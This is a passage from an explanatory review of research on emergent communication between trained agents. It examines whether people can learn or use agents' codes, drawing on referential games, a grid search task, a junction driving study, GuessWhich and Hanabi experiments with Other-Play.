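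The most important change was to alter the photographs at random during training. The program cropped, resized and blurred each picture and shifted its colours, separately for the sender and the receiver. A message encoding the exact brightness of a few pixels would then be of little use, because those pixels would look different in the receiver's copy, though a dog in the picture would usually still be recognizable.

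The researchers trained agents with and without these alterations, and with either a shared vision network or one for each agent. Chance is 0.8%:

| Pictures in training | Vision network | Familiar categories | New categories | Random noise | Familiar categories, altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Separate | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% | 1.9% |
| Identical | Shared | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% | 0.9% |
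| Altered | Separate | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% | 65.6% |
| Altered | Shared | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% | 64.4% |

Ordinary game scores favor the agents trained on identical pictures, which did better even on categories they had never seen. But those agents could also communicate about images of pure noise, and they did little or no better than chance when each saw a slightly different version of a photograph. A person would have even more trouble using their code than a partner with a differently cropped copy, because people don't see pictures as lists of pixel values.

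Dessì and colleagues also measured how closely the symbols matched the categories of the photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents with altered pictures and separate vision networks scored 0.58, nearly the same as a standard method for sorting pictures into groups (0.59). For agents with identical pictures and a shared network, the match was no better than chance. Among the nine most frequent symbols of one sender, one covered birds on branches and another dogs indoors. English has no single word for either, but a person could easily learn both. Other groups were vaguer, such as man-made things with simple flat shapes.

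Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, had similar results with another game of 128 pictures. When they cropped, rotated and recoloured the pictures separately for the two agents, messages from networks with vision trained from scratch contained about as much information about the objects as messages from networks with pretrained vision. Giving the agents a second task, guessing how far the sender's picture had been rotated, also made the messages reflect the objects more closely.

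Failing to communicate about noise doesn't prove that a code is meaningful. The appendix to *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* describes a retest of the older sender that saw all the candidates. After training with 127 distractors and no alterations, it was right 31.2% of the time on photographs and 0.8% on noise. The same design had done well with random numbers in the two-picture game, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They also did not test whether their own agents' symbols are clear enough for people to use.

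### Success with opposite meanings

Two agents can succeed even when they give the same signals opposite meanings. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, simulated a game in which one agent sees a red or green light and sends a signal, and the other opens or closes a switch. Both get a reward if the action suits the light, but neither knows in advance which action suits which light. The sender can't see what the receiver does, and the receiver can't see the light. The agents swap roles from round to round.

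Suppose that red calls for opening the switch and green for closing it. The following habits always earn the reward:

| | Signal for red | Signal for green | Action on hearing X | Action on hearing Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | X | Y | Close | Open |
| Agent B | Y | X | Open | Close |

When the light is red and A sends X, B opens the switch and both get the reward. But A would have closed the switch if it had received X itself. If A assumed that B interpreted X the same way, A would wrongly conclude that red calls for closing the switch.

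Kondylidis and colleagues ran this simulation 1,000 times. After 10,000 rounds, the pairs almost always got the reward, but in about half of the rounds the receiver did something the sender would not have done. The two agents' interpretations nearly always matched in about 40% of runs and almost never matched in another 40%.

The problem appeared when a third agent joined. To make both A and B open the switch, the newcomer would have to send Y to A and X to B, so no single vocabulary would work with both. After another 10,000 rounds, the average reward was still only 80% of the maximum. Groups that had shared interpretations recovered, but those with opposite ones did not. When three agents all played with one another from the start, their interpretations matched in 98% of rounds and they adapted well to a fourth, but having three agents was not enough if two of them never played together.

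These agents were simple programs that kept a tally of past rewards, not neural networks, and no people took part. The misunderstandings also depended on the agents not seeing each other's actions. A person who sees the correct picture after every guess has more information, so we can't infer much from the 40% figure about how often this would happen with people. Still, the simulation suggests an easy check, which is to have someone who has learned to read an agent's symbols also try to send them, either to the same agent or to another that uses the same code.

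Success and agreement do not always occur together, so some researchers measure them separately. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) reports both how often agents succeed and how likely two agents are to use the same symbol for the same scene.

### Controls for a test with people

A study with people needs controls that separate understanding from other ways of being right. Consider four imaginary participants in a game with two pictures, where half of the objects are alive. One tends to pick the odder picture whatever the message is, and the target happens to be the odder one in 60% of trials. Another knows only which symbols stand for living things. A third has memorized which photographs go with which symbols, and the last knows which object each symbol stands for. They would score roughly as follows:

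| Participant | Random pairs | Reassigned symbols | Same-category distractors | New images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the odder picture | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Knows living from non-living | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Has memorized photographs | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Knows the objects | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers reassign symbols by shuffling the messages among the trials, so that each symbol appears as often as before but is no longer related to the target. Any remaining accuracy above 50% must come from something other than the message, such as a preference for odd pictures. The control rules out such explanations for the rest of the original score.

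With same-category distractors, a cat appears next to a dog and a car next to a truck. Success on these pairs means that people aren't relying on the broad category alone. People who fail may still share a broad concept with the sender, such as "animal". Researchers should also test the trained receiver on these pairs, because if it fails too, the messages may not contain the finer information.

Testing with new images rules out memory for particular photographs. Ideally, the person and the sender also see different photographs of the target, which rules out cues such as an unusual shade or texture in a single picture. Testing with new categories is not enough if both players see the same photograph. The agents that Dessì and colleagues trained on identical pictures got 92.7% right on new categories, but their code also worked on noise.

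Researchers can calculate a one-distinction baseline without extra participants. For each simple distinction, such as living or non-living, indoors or outdoors, and light or dark, they find the share m of trials in which the two pictures differ on it. Someone who knew only that distinction would score (1 + m)/2. If people do clearly better than the highest of these baselines, no listed distinction alone can explain their success. Two together still might, since two independent even splits would allow 87.5% with random pairs. With 300 independent answers, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so that many answers are barely enough to distinguish an accuracy of 80% from the 75% that one such split allows.

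## How fast people learn an agent's vocabulary

With enough practice and feedback, a person can memorize any small dictionary, however arbitrary. A code that nobody can read at first sight may still be usable after an hour or a week of practice. Very few researchers have measured how long this takes for codes made by neural agents, but the minimum time is easy to calculate.

### The least practice an arbitrary code demands

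Suppose that a code has K symbols, each with its own meaning. Every round shows one symbol at random, and the learner sees the right answer after each guess and never forgets it. The learner then has to meet each symbol once. When j symbols have already come up, the chance that the next round brings a new one is (K − j)/K, so the average wait for it is K/(K − j) rounds. Adding up the waits gives

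K (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K)

A learner needs about 29 rounds to learn 10 symbols and 519 to learn 100. The last few symbols take much of that time. With 100 symbols, the first 90 take about 226 rounds and the last ten take 293. A learner who knows that no two symbols share a meaning can work out the last one by elimination. For K symbols, this saves K rounds on average, which reduces the totals to about 19 and 419.

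Agents rarely use their symbols equally often, and a symbol that the sender uses in 1% of rounds takes 100 rounds on average to appear. Learners also need more rounds when feedback is poorer. If they choose among ten meanings and find out only whether they were right, each mistake rules out just one meaning. They then need 5.4 encounters with a symbol on average to learn it, instead of the one they would need if told the correct meaning (ignoring what they learn from other symbols). Without feedback or any other clue to the meanings, more rounds don't help.

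A learner needs fewer rounds to learn a code that has structure. Nine unrelated symbols take about 25 rounds. If nine messages instead combine three colour symbols with three shape symbols, and the learner knows this, about seven rounds are enough, because every round teaches both a colour and a shape. Experiments with people have found such compositional languages easier to learn, and *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022) notes that experiments with neural agents have confirmed this.

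Tokens with positions can help in a similar way. For example, nine tokens in a three-by-three square could stand for nine areas of a field. If the layout matches the field exactly, except that it may be rotated or mirrored, only eight dictionaries are possible, compared with 362,880 for nine unrelated symbols. A learner who finds out what one corner token stands for has two possible dictionaries left, and can rule out one of them by learning the meaning of a suitable second token. The learner can then infer the other seven meanings.

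Context has the opposite effect. If each of ten symbols means something different in each of five situations, the average number of rounds needed to see all 50 combinations is 225, up from 29 for the ten symbols alone. A learner who doesn't notice that the situation matters will also find that the same interpretation of a symbol is right in one round and wrong in the next.

### Looking for a lost child

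Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, had people practise with tokens with and without meaningful positions. In their game, a parent searches for a lost child on a 9 × 9 grid. The child sends one token to say where it is, and the parent, who can see only nearby cells, has up to 20 steps to reach the child. Two agents had first learned to play the game together.

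The agents used nine prototype tokens, which are learned vectors like those on the map of animals and vehicles. Each token stood for a patch of about nine grid cells on average, and tokens that lay close together tended to stand for neighbouring patches. Distances between tokens accounted for about half of the variation in distances between the places they referred to (r² ≈ 0.5). For one-hot tokens, which are all equally far apart, r² was 0.

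The researchers recruited 106 people online and kept 76 after removing those who did not finish or failed an attention check. Each person used one kind of token and played 20 trials as the parent and 20 as the child. Half of the participants started as the parent, and the rest started as the child. The screen showed the grid next to a panel of numbered tokens.

- As the parent, the person saw one highlighted token and moved with the arrow keys.
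- As the child, the person chose one token to send and then watched a replay of the path that the parent agent took.

Nobody told the participants what any token meant. The prototype group saw the tokens arranged on a panel according to the agents' own vectors, reduced to two dimensions. The one-hot group saw the same layout, but with the tokens assigned to positions at random for each person, so only the prototype group could learn anything from a token's position.

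| Measure | Prototype tokens | One-hot tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to find the child, both roles | 12.74 | 13.64 |
| Steps, person as the child | 13.09 | 14.54 |
| Correlation between trial number and reaction time, person as the child | −0.24 | −0.08 |

Teams with prototype tokens needed fewer steps than teams with one-hot tokens (p = 0.017). Nearly all of the advantage came from trials in which the person was the child and had to send a token (p = 0.001). In those trials the difference was 0.83 standard deviations, which is large for a study of this kind. The difference was not significant when the person was the parent. Assuming the overall averages weight both roles equally, teams with a human parent took about 12.4 steps with prototype tokens and 12.7 with one-hot tokens. Karten and colleagues suggest that a human parent who gets an unhelpful token keeps exploring, while the agent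 acts on it anyway.

### Whether people learned the tokens

In the thesis *Emergent Communication and Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Teams*, which includes the same experiment, Karten (2023) writes that people learned the prototype tokens "faster and better" than one-hot ones. "Better" refers to the number of steps, and "faster" to reaction time, the time people took to choose a token or a move. Reaction time fell as the trials went on, and it fell more consistently for people sending prototype tokens than for those sending one-hot tokens.

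The one-hot group had the same buttons and the same amount of practice, so its weak trend suggests that getting used to the buttons explains little of the prototype group's speed-up. Prototype tokens probably became easier to choose, but that doesn't mean people chose the right ones more often. Karten and colleagues found no direct sign that team performance improved with practice.

This weakens the claim that people were learning a vocabulary, since someone who knows more tokens should need fewer steps. The improvement may have been too small to see, because the players started at random places and some trials were much harder than others. The prototype group's advantage may also have been there almost from the start and had little to do with learning. The two groups presumably played with separately trained agents, and if one parent agent was better at searching, its human partners would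 have looked better too.

Twenty trials also give people little time to learn nine tokens. If all nine are equally common, a person in the parent role sees about eight of them in 20 trials and has a 36% chance of seeing all nine. A person in the child role can do better by trying each token in turn, which takes nine trials and leaves 11 to apply what the replays showed.

Karten and colleagues measured steps, reaction time, and the share of trials in which the parent found the child. They did not measure how many tokens each person knew at the end, so the study has no final accuracy to compare with the 68% or 70% from earlier experiments. A short final test in which people saw each token and clicked on the area it stood for would have provided one. A group that played without messages would have shown how much either kind of token helped.

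### A budget for messages

Besides having limited memory, a human partner may be unable to follow agents that exchange messages at every time step. The same researchers therefore trained agents to send fewer messages, using a method that Karten, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Enforcers*, an earlier version of the paper.

Each agent has a gate, a part of its network that determines at every step whether its message goes out. Training proceeds in three phases:

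1. The gate stays open, so that the agents can develop a code without having to ration it.
2. The agents start to control the gate but lose some reward whenever they leave it closed.
3. The researchers set a budget b, the share of possible messages that the agents should send, and the agents lose reward if the share they actually send, c, differs from it.

The penalty in the last phase depends on the distance between the share of possible messages the agents send, c, and their budget, b. This distance is the difference between c and b, divided by b if the agents send too little and by 1 − b if they send too much. With a budget of 30%, agents that send 65% of possible messages are halfway between the budget and the maximum, so the distance is 0.5. Two further terms depend on how quickly the distance is changing and how much of it has built up over time. A stricter version blocks every message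 over the budget.

The agents succeeded almost as often when they sent fewer messages. At a simulated road junction where no car can see any other, they succeeded 95.9% of the time when they sent every possible message, 94.7% when they sent about 45% of them and 93.1% when they sent about 26%. Many of the messages had been redundant, and one token that the agents often used carried no information.

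### Fewer messages at the junction

In the human test, a person drove one car through this junction among five to nine cars driven by agents. Each trial lasted up to 40 steps, and at every step the person chose to go or brake. Of the 142 people recruited, 126 completed the session of 20 trials. They formed three groups. The agents sent all possible messages in one group, half of them in another and 30% in the third.

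In this experiment, the interface translated each message into black warning triangles on the cells where another car might be, so participants did not have to learn any tokens. The experiment therefore tests how much information a person can use, not how fast people learn a vocabulary. The junction code needed translating because it depended heavily on context. Agents sent the same token from several places, often regardless of lane, and sent it whether they were about to go or brake. They typically sent a message on entering the junction and only occasionally after that, so their partners had to combine new messages with what they remembered.

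| Messages sent | Trials without a collision | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74.6% | 1.12 s |
| 50% | 80.1% | 0.98 s |
| 30% | 79.1% | 1.16 s |

People succeeded about five percentage points more often with fewer messages (p = 0.026). This p-value treats all 2,408 trials as independent, although each person contributed about 19 of them and some people are better drivers than others. A standard correction would raise p above 0.05 if differences between people accounted for just over 1% of the variation in success, so the benefit is plausible but not well established.

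Karten and colleagues use reaction time as an indicator of mental workload and conclude that a moderate number of messages reduces that workload. They suggest that frequent messages overload people and that rare ones are hard to recall. They call the pattern an inverted U, but the workload is lowest in the middle of their results, so the pattern is U-shaped.

Workload doesn't explain the results well. The group with the fewest messages had the slowest reactions but avoided collisions more often than the group that got every message. Slow reactions may be a sign of overload, or of care. Fewer messages could also help by removing misleading triangles, since one token could refer to several places and most of the cells it marked would have been empty.

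Asking people is a more direct way to measure workload. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), participants filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, after each four-minute round with an agent. The agents could act no faster than an average human player, which removed one source of time pressure. There seems to be no experiment that varies how long people have to interpret an agent's token, so nobody knows how much of a learned vocabulary people could still use in a hurry.

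Translating agents' messages can spare people from having to learn the vocabulary, and so can changing what the agents learn. Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024) take the second approach in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, where they align the agents' messages with an existing embedding space during training.

### A new network as the learner

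The lost-child experiment appears to be almost the only study that trained people on a lexicon made by neural agents. Four searches of the preprint archive arXiv, three of them limited to papers from 2024 onwards, found no others. The searches did not cover PubMed or conferences on human-computer interaction, which may well include some. In the closest case, the pilot in which six people got feedback on agents' sketches, 30 games per sender produced little clear improvement.

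Researchers more often teach agents' codes to other networks than to people. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, Capone (2026) trained one network to infer a rule for changing a coloured grid and describe it in eight symbols from an alphabet of 32. A second network had to apply the rule to a new grid. Capone then froze the first network and gave its messages to a new network, which began to act on them within 2,000 training steps. After 8,000 steps, the new network solved 11 to 15% of problems with new three-step rules, compared with 16 to 19% for the original partners and 0.4% for a new network given shuffled messages.

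These numbers are a poor guide to how long a person would need, since a training step usually covers many examples at once. In Capone's comparison of two training methods, the first network gave a simple rule the same message in 87% of cases when it learned only from its partner's success, and in 56% when it learned from detailed information about its partner's errors. Someone who memorizes whole messages would presumably prefer the more consistent code.

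There was also less to learn from it. In a test with 239 families of rules, this code had only about 50 different messages, and a program that looked up each message identified the right family 9% of the time. With the less consistent code, looking up the exact message worked 22% of the time, and looking up the most similar known message worked 42%. Similarities between messages would therefore help someone learn the less consistent code, if people can see them.

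A code that a new network learns quickly may be slow for a person to learn, and vice versa. *Simulating the Emergence of Differential Case Marking with Communicating Neural-Network Agents* (2025) points out that its agents had to learn from statistics which things typically act and which are acted on, whereas people learning the same artificial language already knew about living and non-living things.

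### How much people can remember

The minimum of 29 rounds for ten symbols assumes a perfect memory. Studies of artificial languages give some idea of what ordinary learners can do, although researchers rather than agents made up the words. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), 45 people learned 15 random words, such as "watopo" and "pikuku", before using them in a referential game. In separate blocks, they saw the words paired with their meanings, guessed meanings and produced the words, so they had much more than one exposure to each word.

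People lose many of the differences between words when they have more words to learn and no partner to help keep them distinct. Capone reanalysed an experiment by Kirby, Cornish and Smith in which each participant learned words for 27 meanings from the previous participant's answers. Within ten learners, the number of different words fell from 27 to between two and five. When the experimenters removed words with more than one meaning before passing the language on, about 16 remained. These losses built up along the chain, so they don't measure how much any one person forgot, but these learners could not pass on an arbitrary vocabulary of 27 words intact.

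Longer practice can make even a strange code usable. In *Autoencoding sensory substitution*, Tóth (2019) trained a network to turn pictures into sounds from which another part of the network could redraw them. He wanted to help blind people perceive images through hearing, which takes months to learn with existing devices. He wore a blindfold for five days and practised distinguishing five hand postures by sounds about one second long. His accuracy was above chance after a few hours.

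The training also rewarded the network for matching high pitch with a high position in the picture, and sounds from the right with shapes on the right, so the sounds were not wholly arbitrary. Tóth designed the system and was the only learner in this test, so someone who knew nothing about how the sounds came about might well have needed longer.

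## What is lost when a person replaces the trained partner

A trained agent usually scores lower with a person who hasn't had much practice than with the partner it trained with on the same task. In the 2020 game with scenes of Mike and Jenny, a speaker that had learned only by playing scored 98% with its own listener and 50% with people, a drop of 48 percentage points.

Much of the drop comes from self-play, which rewards whatever the pair agrees on, including conventions that no outsider shares. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they score nothing. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. But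 the nine are identical, so an agent from another pair has probably settled on a different one. Agents from different pairs therefore match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, but agents trained by self-play learn to avoid it because they can score 1 with their own partners.

Private conventions are not the only cause of a drop in score. People may be careless or new to the game, and a trained listener may be better or worse than they are at the task itself. A useful reference is how well two people do together. In the game with Mike and Jenny, Lazaridou and colleagues had one person choose the most helpful of several existing captions for another person, who then found the right scene in 97% of 50 games. When a simple rule picked the human captions instead, people got 87% right and a trained listener got 73%. The best trained speaker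 scored 83% with its listener and 86% with people, but this rise may only mean that people read English better than the listener did. The 86% was still well below what two people achieved together.

### Sending people's descriptions to a trained listener

*Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, which contains the experiment with the token map, also tested the reverse, replacing the trained sender's tokens with people's words. A language model converted the names of the ten picture classes into points with three coordinates, and these points became the agents' tokens. The agents then trained on eight classes, with one animal and one vehicle left out. The sender also learned from 100 pictures paired with the right token. Tucker and colleagues trained five pairs of agents for each of the 24 possible combinations of missing classes, 120 in all.

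Separately, 51 crowdworkers described photographs from the same collection, using words such as "puppy" or "furry". The program converted their descriptions into points the same way it converted the class names, then sent the points to the listener, which had to choose between two pictures.

| Message to the listener | Eight familiar classes | Two unfamiliar classes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained sender's token | 93% | 66% |
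| English class name | 93% | 58% |
| Crowdworker's description | 70% | 56% |

When crowdworkers replaced the trained sender on familiar classes, accuracy fell by 23 points and the chance-corrected score fell from 0.86 to 0.40. On unfamiliar classes, the crowdworkers' descriptions gave 56% accuracy, a corrected score of 0.12. The trained sender reached only 66% on these classes, so most of that shortfall reflects what the agents had not learned about the classes rather than the change of partner.

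These figures are more likely accuracies than mean rewards, although the caption of the original table labels them mean reward. The text discusses accuracy, and another test supports that reading. The game gave a reward of 0.75 for confusing two animals or two vehicles. Of the 28 pairs of familiar classes, 13 are of this kind, so blind guessing would give an average reward of ½ + ½ × (13/28) × 0.75, or about 67%. If the 70% were a reward, the listener would have understood almost nothing. But when the listener received only the word "animal" or "vehicle" in another test on the same classes, the results were 59 to 61%, which would be worse than guessing if they were rewards.

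Even as an accuracy, 70% is modest, because a listener that could only tell animals from vehicles would score 77% by getting all 15 mixed pairs right and guessing half of the rest correctly.

The listener handled English class names well because it had trained on those tokens, but it had trouble with other points in the same space. A description such as "small and white" may lie far from every class name, and compressing the language model's 768 numbers to three probably made this worse. The test also put the crowdworkers at a disadvantage because the program paired each picture with a random description of another picture from the same class, so a black cat could be described as "white". Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that this probably understates how helpful people's descriptions are. A person who saw the actual picture might therefore do better than 70%.

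Partial credit for near misses helped produce readable clusters on the map, but it may also have had a drawback here. When the researchers penalized all errors equally, accuracy with descriptions of familiar classes was 76%. For unfamiliar classes it was 54%, slightly lower than with partial credit.

### Private meanings in human sentences

Training a speaker on English captions first doesn't prevent a drop in score when a person replaces its partner. In the game with Mike and Jenny, one speaker learned from human captions and then trained on the game's reward alone. It scored 82% with its trained listener and 62% with people. Its English had broken down, and one of its messages was little more than the word "camping" repeated. When Lazaridou and colleagues penalized the speaker for departing from its original captions, its score with people rose to 69%, still below the 77 to 78% for speakers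 that had learned from captions without playing the game.

They then removed bad English as a possible cause by allowing the speaker to send only captions that people had written for the target picture. All it could learn was which of these to choose. The researchers varied how much of the two agents could change during training:

| What the game could change | Trained listener | People | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
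| Speaker's choice of caption | 88% | 92% | −4 |
| Also the speaker's vision network | 92% | 90% | 2 |
| Also the listener's vision network | 96% | 88% | 8 |

Across the three versions, accuracy rose with the trained listener and fell with people, even though every message was a correct human sentence. With more parts free to adapt, the agents could develop more private meanings between them, as they probably did with "Mike has a hat". If each human score is based on 400 answers, as in the main comparison, the fall from 92% to 88% is about two standard errors, so the trend is plausible but not certain.

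A listener that does not adapt to the speaker predicts people's accuracy much better than one trained with the speaker. Lazaridou's team trained a listener on human captions and then froze it. For the speakers that produced English, its accuracy was always within 9 points of people's, while the accuracy of listeners trained with the speakers was up to 23 points too high. When the frozen listener was also used in training, human scores rose by 1 to 6 points for three of the four speakers tested and fell by 3 for the fourth.

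### Questions about a hidden picture

One message may not be enough for a person to get used to an agent. Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, tested a longer exchange in English. In their game, GuessWhich, an agent called ALICE has a secret photograph and a person has to find it among similar ones. Both first see a short description of it. The person asks nine questions, which ALICE answers, and then clicks on photographs until the right one comes up. The score is the number of clicks.

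One version of ALICE had learned to imitate answers from conversations between people. The other had then practised with a questioning agent through reinforcement learning, in which the reward depended on how well the questioner could identify the picture. Crowdworkers played 560 games, half with each version, and each worker played ten. The researchers also had questioning agents play:

| Questioner | ALICE, imitation only | ALICE, after practice |
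|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Agent, imitation only | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Agent, after practice | 4.7 | 4.7 |

When both agents had practised, they needed 4.7 guesses instead of 5.6. People did no better with the practised version of ALICE, one of the agents, than with the unpractised version (p = 0.44), and they rated the two about equally on accuracy, fluency and four other qualities. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that improvement when agents work with each other does not seem to predict improvement when they work with people.

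A simpler explanation for this result, suggested by the table, is that practice had mainly improved the questioner, which people replaced in the test. With either version of ALICE, the practised questioner did better than the unpractised one, but switching to the practised ALICE reduced the number of guesses by at most 0.3. The test therefore left out the agent that had improved most. Having people answer the practised questioner would have been more informative, and the paper proposes this for future work.

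The experiment could not have detected a gain of 0.3 guesses with people. The reported margins give a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from about 0.4 fewer guesses with the practised ALICE to about 1.1 more. People clearly needed more guesses than the questioning agents did, but this doesn't show that ALICE's answers had private meanings, because the agents may have been better at sorting pictures that a vision network had selected for their similarity.

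### People as speakers and listeners

In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the same students guessed pictures from the agents' captions and wrote captions for the agents to interpret. For each method, the agents played 1,000 games as the speaker and 400 as the listener. Both roles are compared with two students playing together, so the trained partner's skill is not the standard. Practice with a growing collection of partners produced both the best speaker and the best listener. This method also did best in both roles in a second game, in which the messages were German translations of English sentences.

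The agents' listening scores are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Gupta's team tried each student's caption on five other students and discarded it unless at least four of the five games had the same result. They also discarded captions that differed too much from the one in the agents' image collection. These filters are a sensible way to remove careless answers, but they also remove unusual and ambiguous messages, which a trained listener is likely to find hardest. The ranking of the methods is therefore more reliable than the measured gap between each method and human performance.

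### Private hints in Hanabi

Agents can also develop private conventions when the rules of a game fix what every message literally means. In the card game Hanabi, players work together to build five stacks, one for each colour, by adding cards in order from 1 to 5. Each card placed earns a point, so the maximum score is 25. The players see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint by naming a colour or a number and pointing out every matching card in the partner's hand. Hints are limited, and the game ends if the players play three cards that don't fit.

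The hint "blue" literally tells the partner which cards are blue. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes two agents that use it to mean "play your leftmost card". This saves hints, but a stranger who takes the hint literally will miss the instruction. Such a convention can also lead a new partner to make a harmful move. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another agent, trained the same way, took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

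Agents trained with this method averaged 23.97 points with their own partners. When the researchers paired agents from separate training runs, a test known as cross-play, the average was 2.52.

### Training on relabelled games

Hu's team developed Other-Play to prevent conventions of this kind. It uses the symmetries of a game, meaning changes of labels that leave the game itself the same. In Hanabi, swapping blue with red everywhere changes nothing important, since all five colours follow the same rules. There are 5! = 120 ways to rearrange the colours. Training works as follows:

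1. At the start of each game, the program draws a random rearrangement of the colours for each agent.
2. Each agent sees the cards and hints through its own rearrangement. A card that is blue to one may be green to the other.
3. When an agent hints "blue", its partner receives the hint under whatever name that colour has for the partner.
4. The agents learn from their shared score, as in self-play.

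Self-play looks for the pair of strategies, π₁ and π₂, with the highest average score J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all rearrangements φ of the labels in the partner's strategy. Under Other-Play, the convention "Blue means play your leftmost card" works in only one game in five, because in the others the partner receives the name of a different colour. The literal meaning works every time, since the hint points to the same cards whatever the colour is called.

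In the lever game, relabelling can shuffle the nine identical levers but not the one that pays 0.9. Choosing one of the nine therefore earns 0.11 on average during training, just as it would with a stranger, so the agents learn to choose the 0.9 lever. They earn 0.1 less with a familiar partner but 0.79 more with a stranger who reasons the same way.

Some private conventions can survive training with Other-Play. One agent trained this way used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works the same however the colours are named. Conventions based on numbers can also survive, because a 1 has to come before a 2, so the numbers are not interchangeable.

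The researchers also tried adding a second task, in which each agent predicts whether its own cards are playable, safe to discard or unknown. They trained 12 agents for each method:

| Training | Own partner | Separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and relabelling | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

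Relabelling helped a lot and barely reduced performance with familiar partners. Card prediction alone helped even more, perhaps because it encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards. Using both together worked best.

### Twenty players from a board-game club

Hu and colleagues tested whether this carries over to people by recruiting 20 members of a board-game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best agent from the combined method and one with an existing self-play agent, in random order and without being told anything about either. Both agents played the same 20 shuffled decks, but each deck was used with a different person for each agent, so nobody played the same deck twice.

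Teams with the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points, compared with 9.15 for teams with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 decks, worse on three and equally well on two (p = 0.004). These averages include points from games that ended with a third mistake, although many Hanabi studies score such games as 0. Third mistakes ended 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. If those games had been scored as 0, the self-play teams could have averaged at most 3.75 points, because only three of their 20 games ended without a third mistake.

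The researchers call the results preliminary. The comparison was small and involved only one agent of each kind, so it gives little indication of how much the results might vary between training runs. The self-play agent also came from earlier work, so relabelling may not have been the only difference between the two agents.

Cross-play scores predicted poorly how well the self-play agent would play with people. It scored 20.99 with other agents that differed from it only in their random starting weights, which suggests a fairly robust partner, but less than half of that with people. Agents with the same design and training can develop the same unusual habits independently, which makes them easier partners than people. Hu and colleagues treat good cross-play as necessary for success with people, but their data give no reason to think it is sufficient.

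The self-play agent scored about 15 points lower with people than in self-play, and the Other-Play agent scored about 8 points lower, if that agent was typical of its group. Some of this drop must reflect the players' limited skill, but it is impossible to say how much because the study had no games between two club members.

### What people expect a hint to mean

People bring conventions to Hanabi, so an agent whose hints carry only their literal meaning may disappoint them. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measured how much people learn from a partner's choices beyond the literal content of the hints. For each card played, the paper calculated the chance that it would not fit, given the hints and all visible cards. Suppose a player knows a card is red or blue and not a 1, and the next cards needed are the red 2 and the blue 4. If eight unseen cards match the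 hints and three of them fit, the play should fail with probability 5/8. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. In a large sample, it should be close to zero if the partner's choices convey nothing beyond the literal content.

In games between people on an online platform, the gap was 26.2 percentage points. Players often chose cards that looked risky on the literal evidence, and they were right to do so. The card that looked safest on that evidence would have failed 15.6% of the time, but the cards they played failed only 5.3%. When people played with artificial partners, the gap was 16.4 points.

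These artificial partners were hand-written programs, so the result doesn't measure how people cope with learned signals, but it does show what kind of partner people can use. One program, Outer, gave informative hints without taking into account how its partner would interpret them. Two others chose hints to prompt a particular action from the person. People took similar literal risks with all three, but their plays failed 34.4% of the time with Outer and as little as 14.4% with the others. Two of the 228 participants supplied 53% of the plays, so the average depends heavily on a few people. The contrast with Outer also appeared among people who had played with more than one program.

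Off-Belief Learning is meant to build such inferences in stages. At the first level, an agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so it learns little beyond the literal content of the hints. At each later level, it interprets them as if they came from an agent one level below. When Fukushima and colleagues tested five levels of these agents with each other, the gap rose from 1.6 to 21.7 points. Higher-level agents took more risks, judged by the literal content of the hints, but failed less often. These simulations cannot show whether people would draw the same inferences as the higher-level agents.

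### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy restricts what the agents can agree on, but in a different way:

| Remedy | What it requires | Private conventions that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | Captions or recorded games | Extra meanings added to ordinary words |
| Varied partners | Many different agents | Habits that all the agents share |
| Relabelling | A known symmetry of the game | Habits that don't depend on the labels |

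Relabelling needs no human data, but it works only if something useful remains when the labels change. In Hanabi, the literal meaning of hints and the order of the numbers remain, but a referential game with ten arbitrary symbols has nothing comparable. If the program shuffled the receiver's symbols in every round, a single symbol would carry no information and accuracy would fall to chance. Longer messages could use patterns such as "the same symbol twice", but these would allow few codes. Relabelling can therefore stop agents from relying on arbitrary choices. Agents can learn which arbitrary choices people have made, such as calling a dog "dog" in English, only from people or their records.

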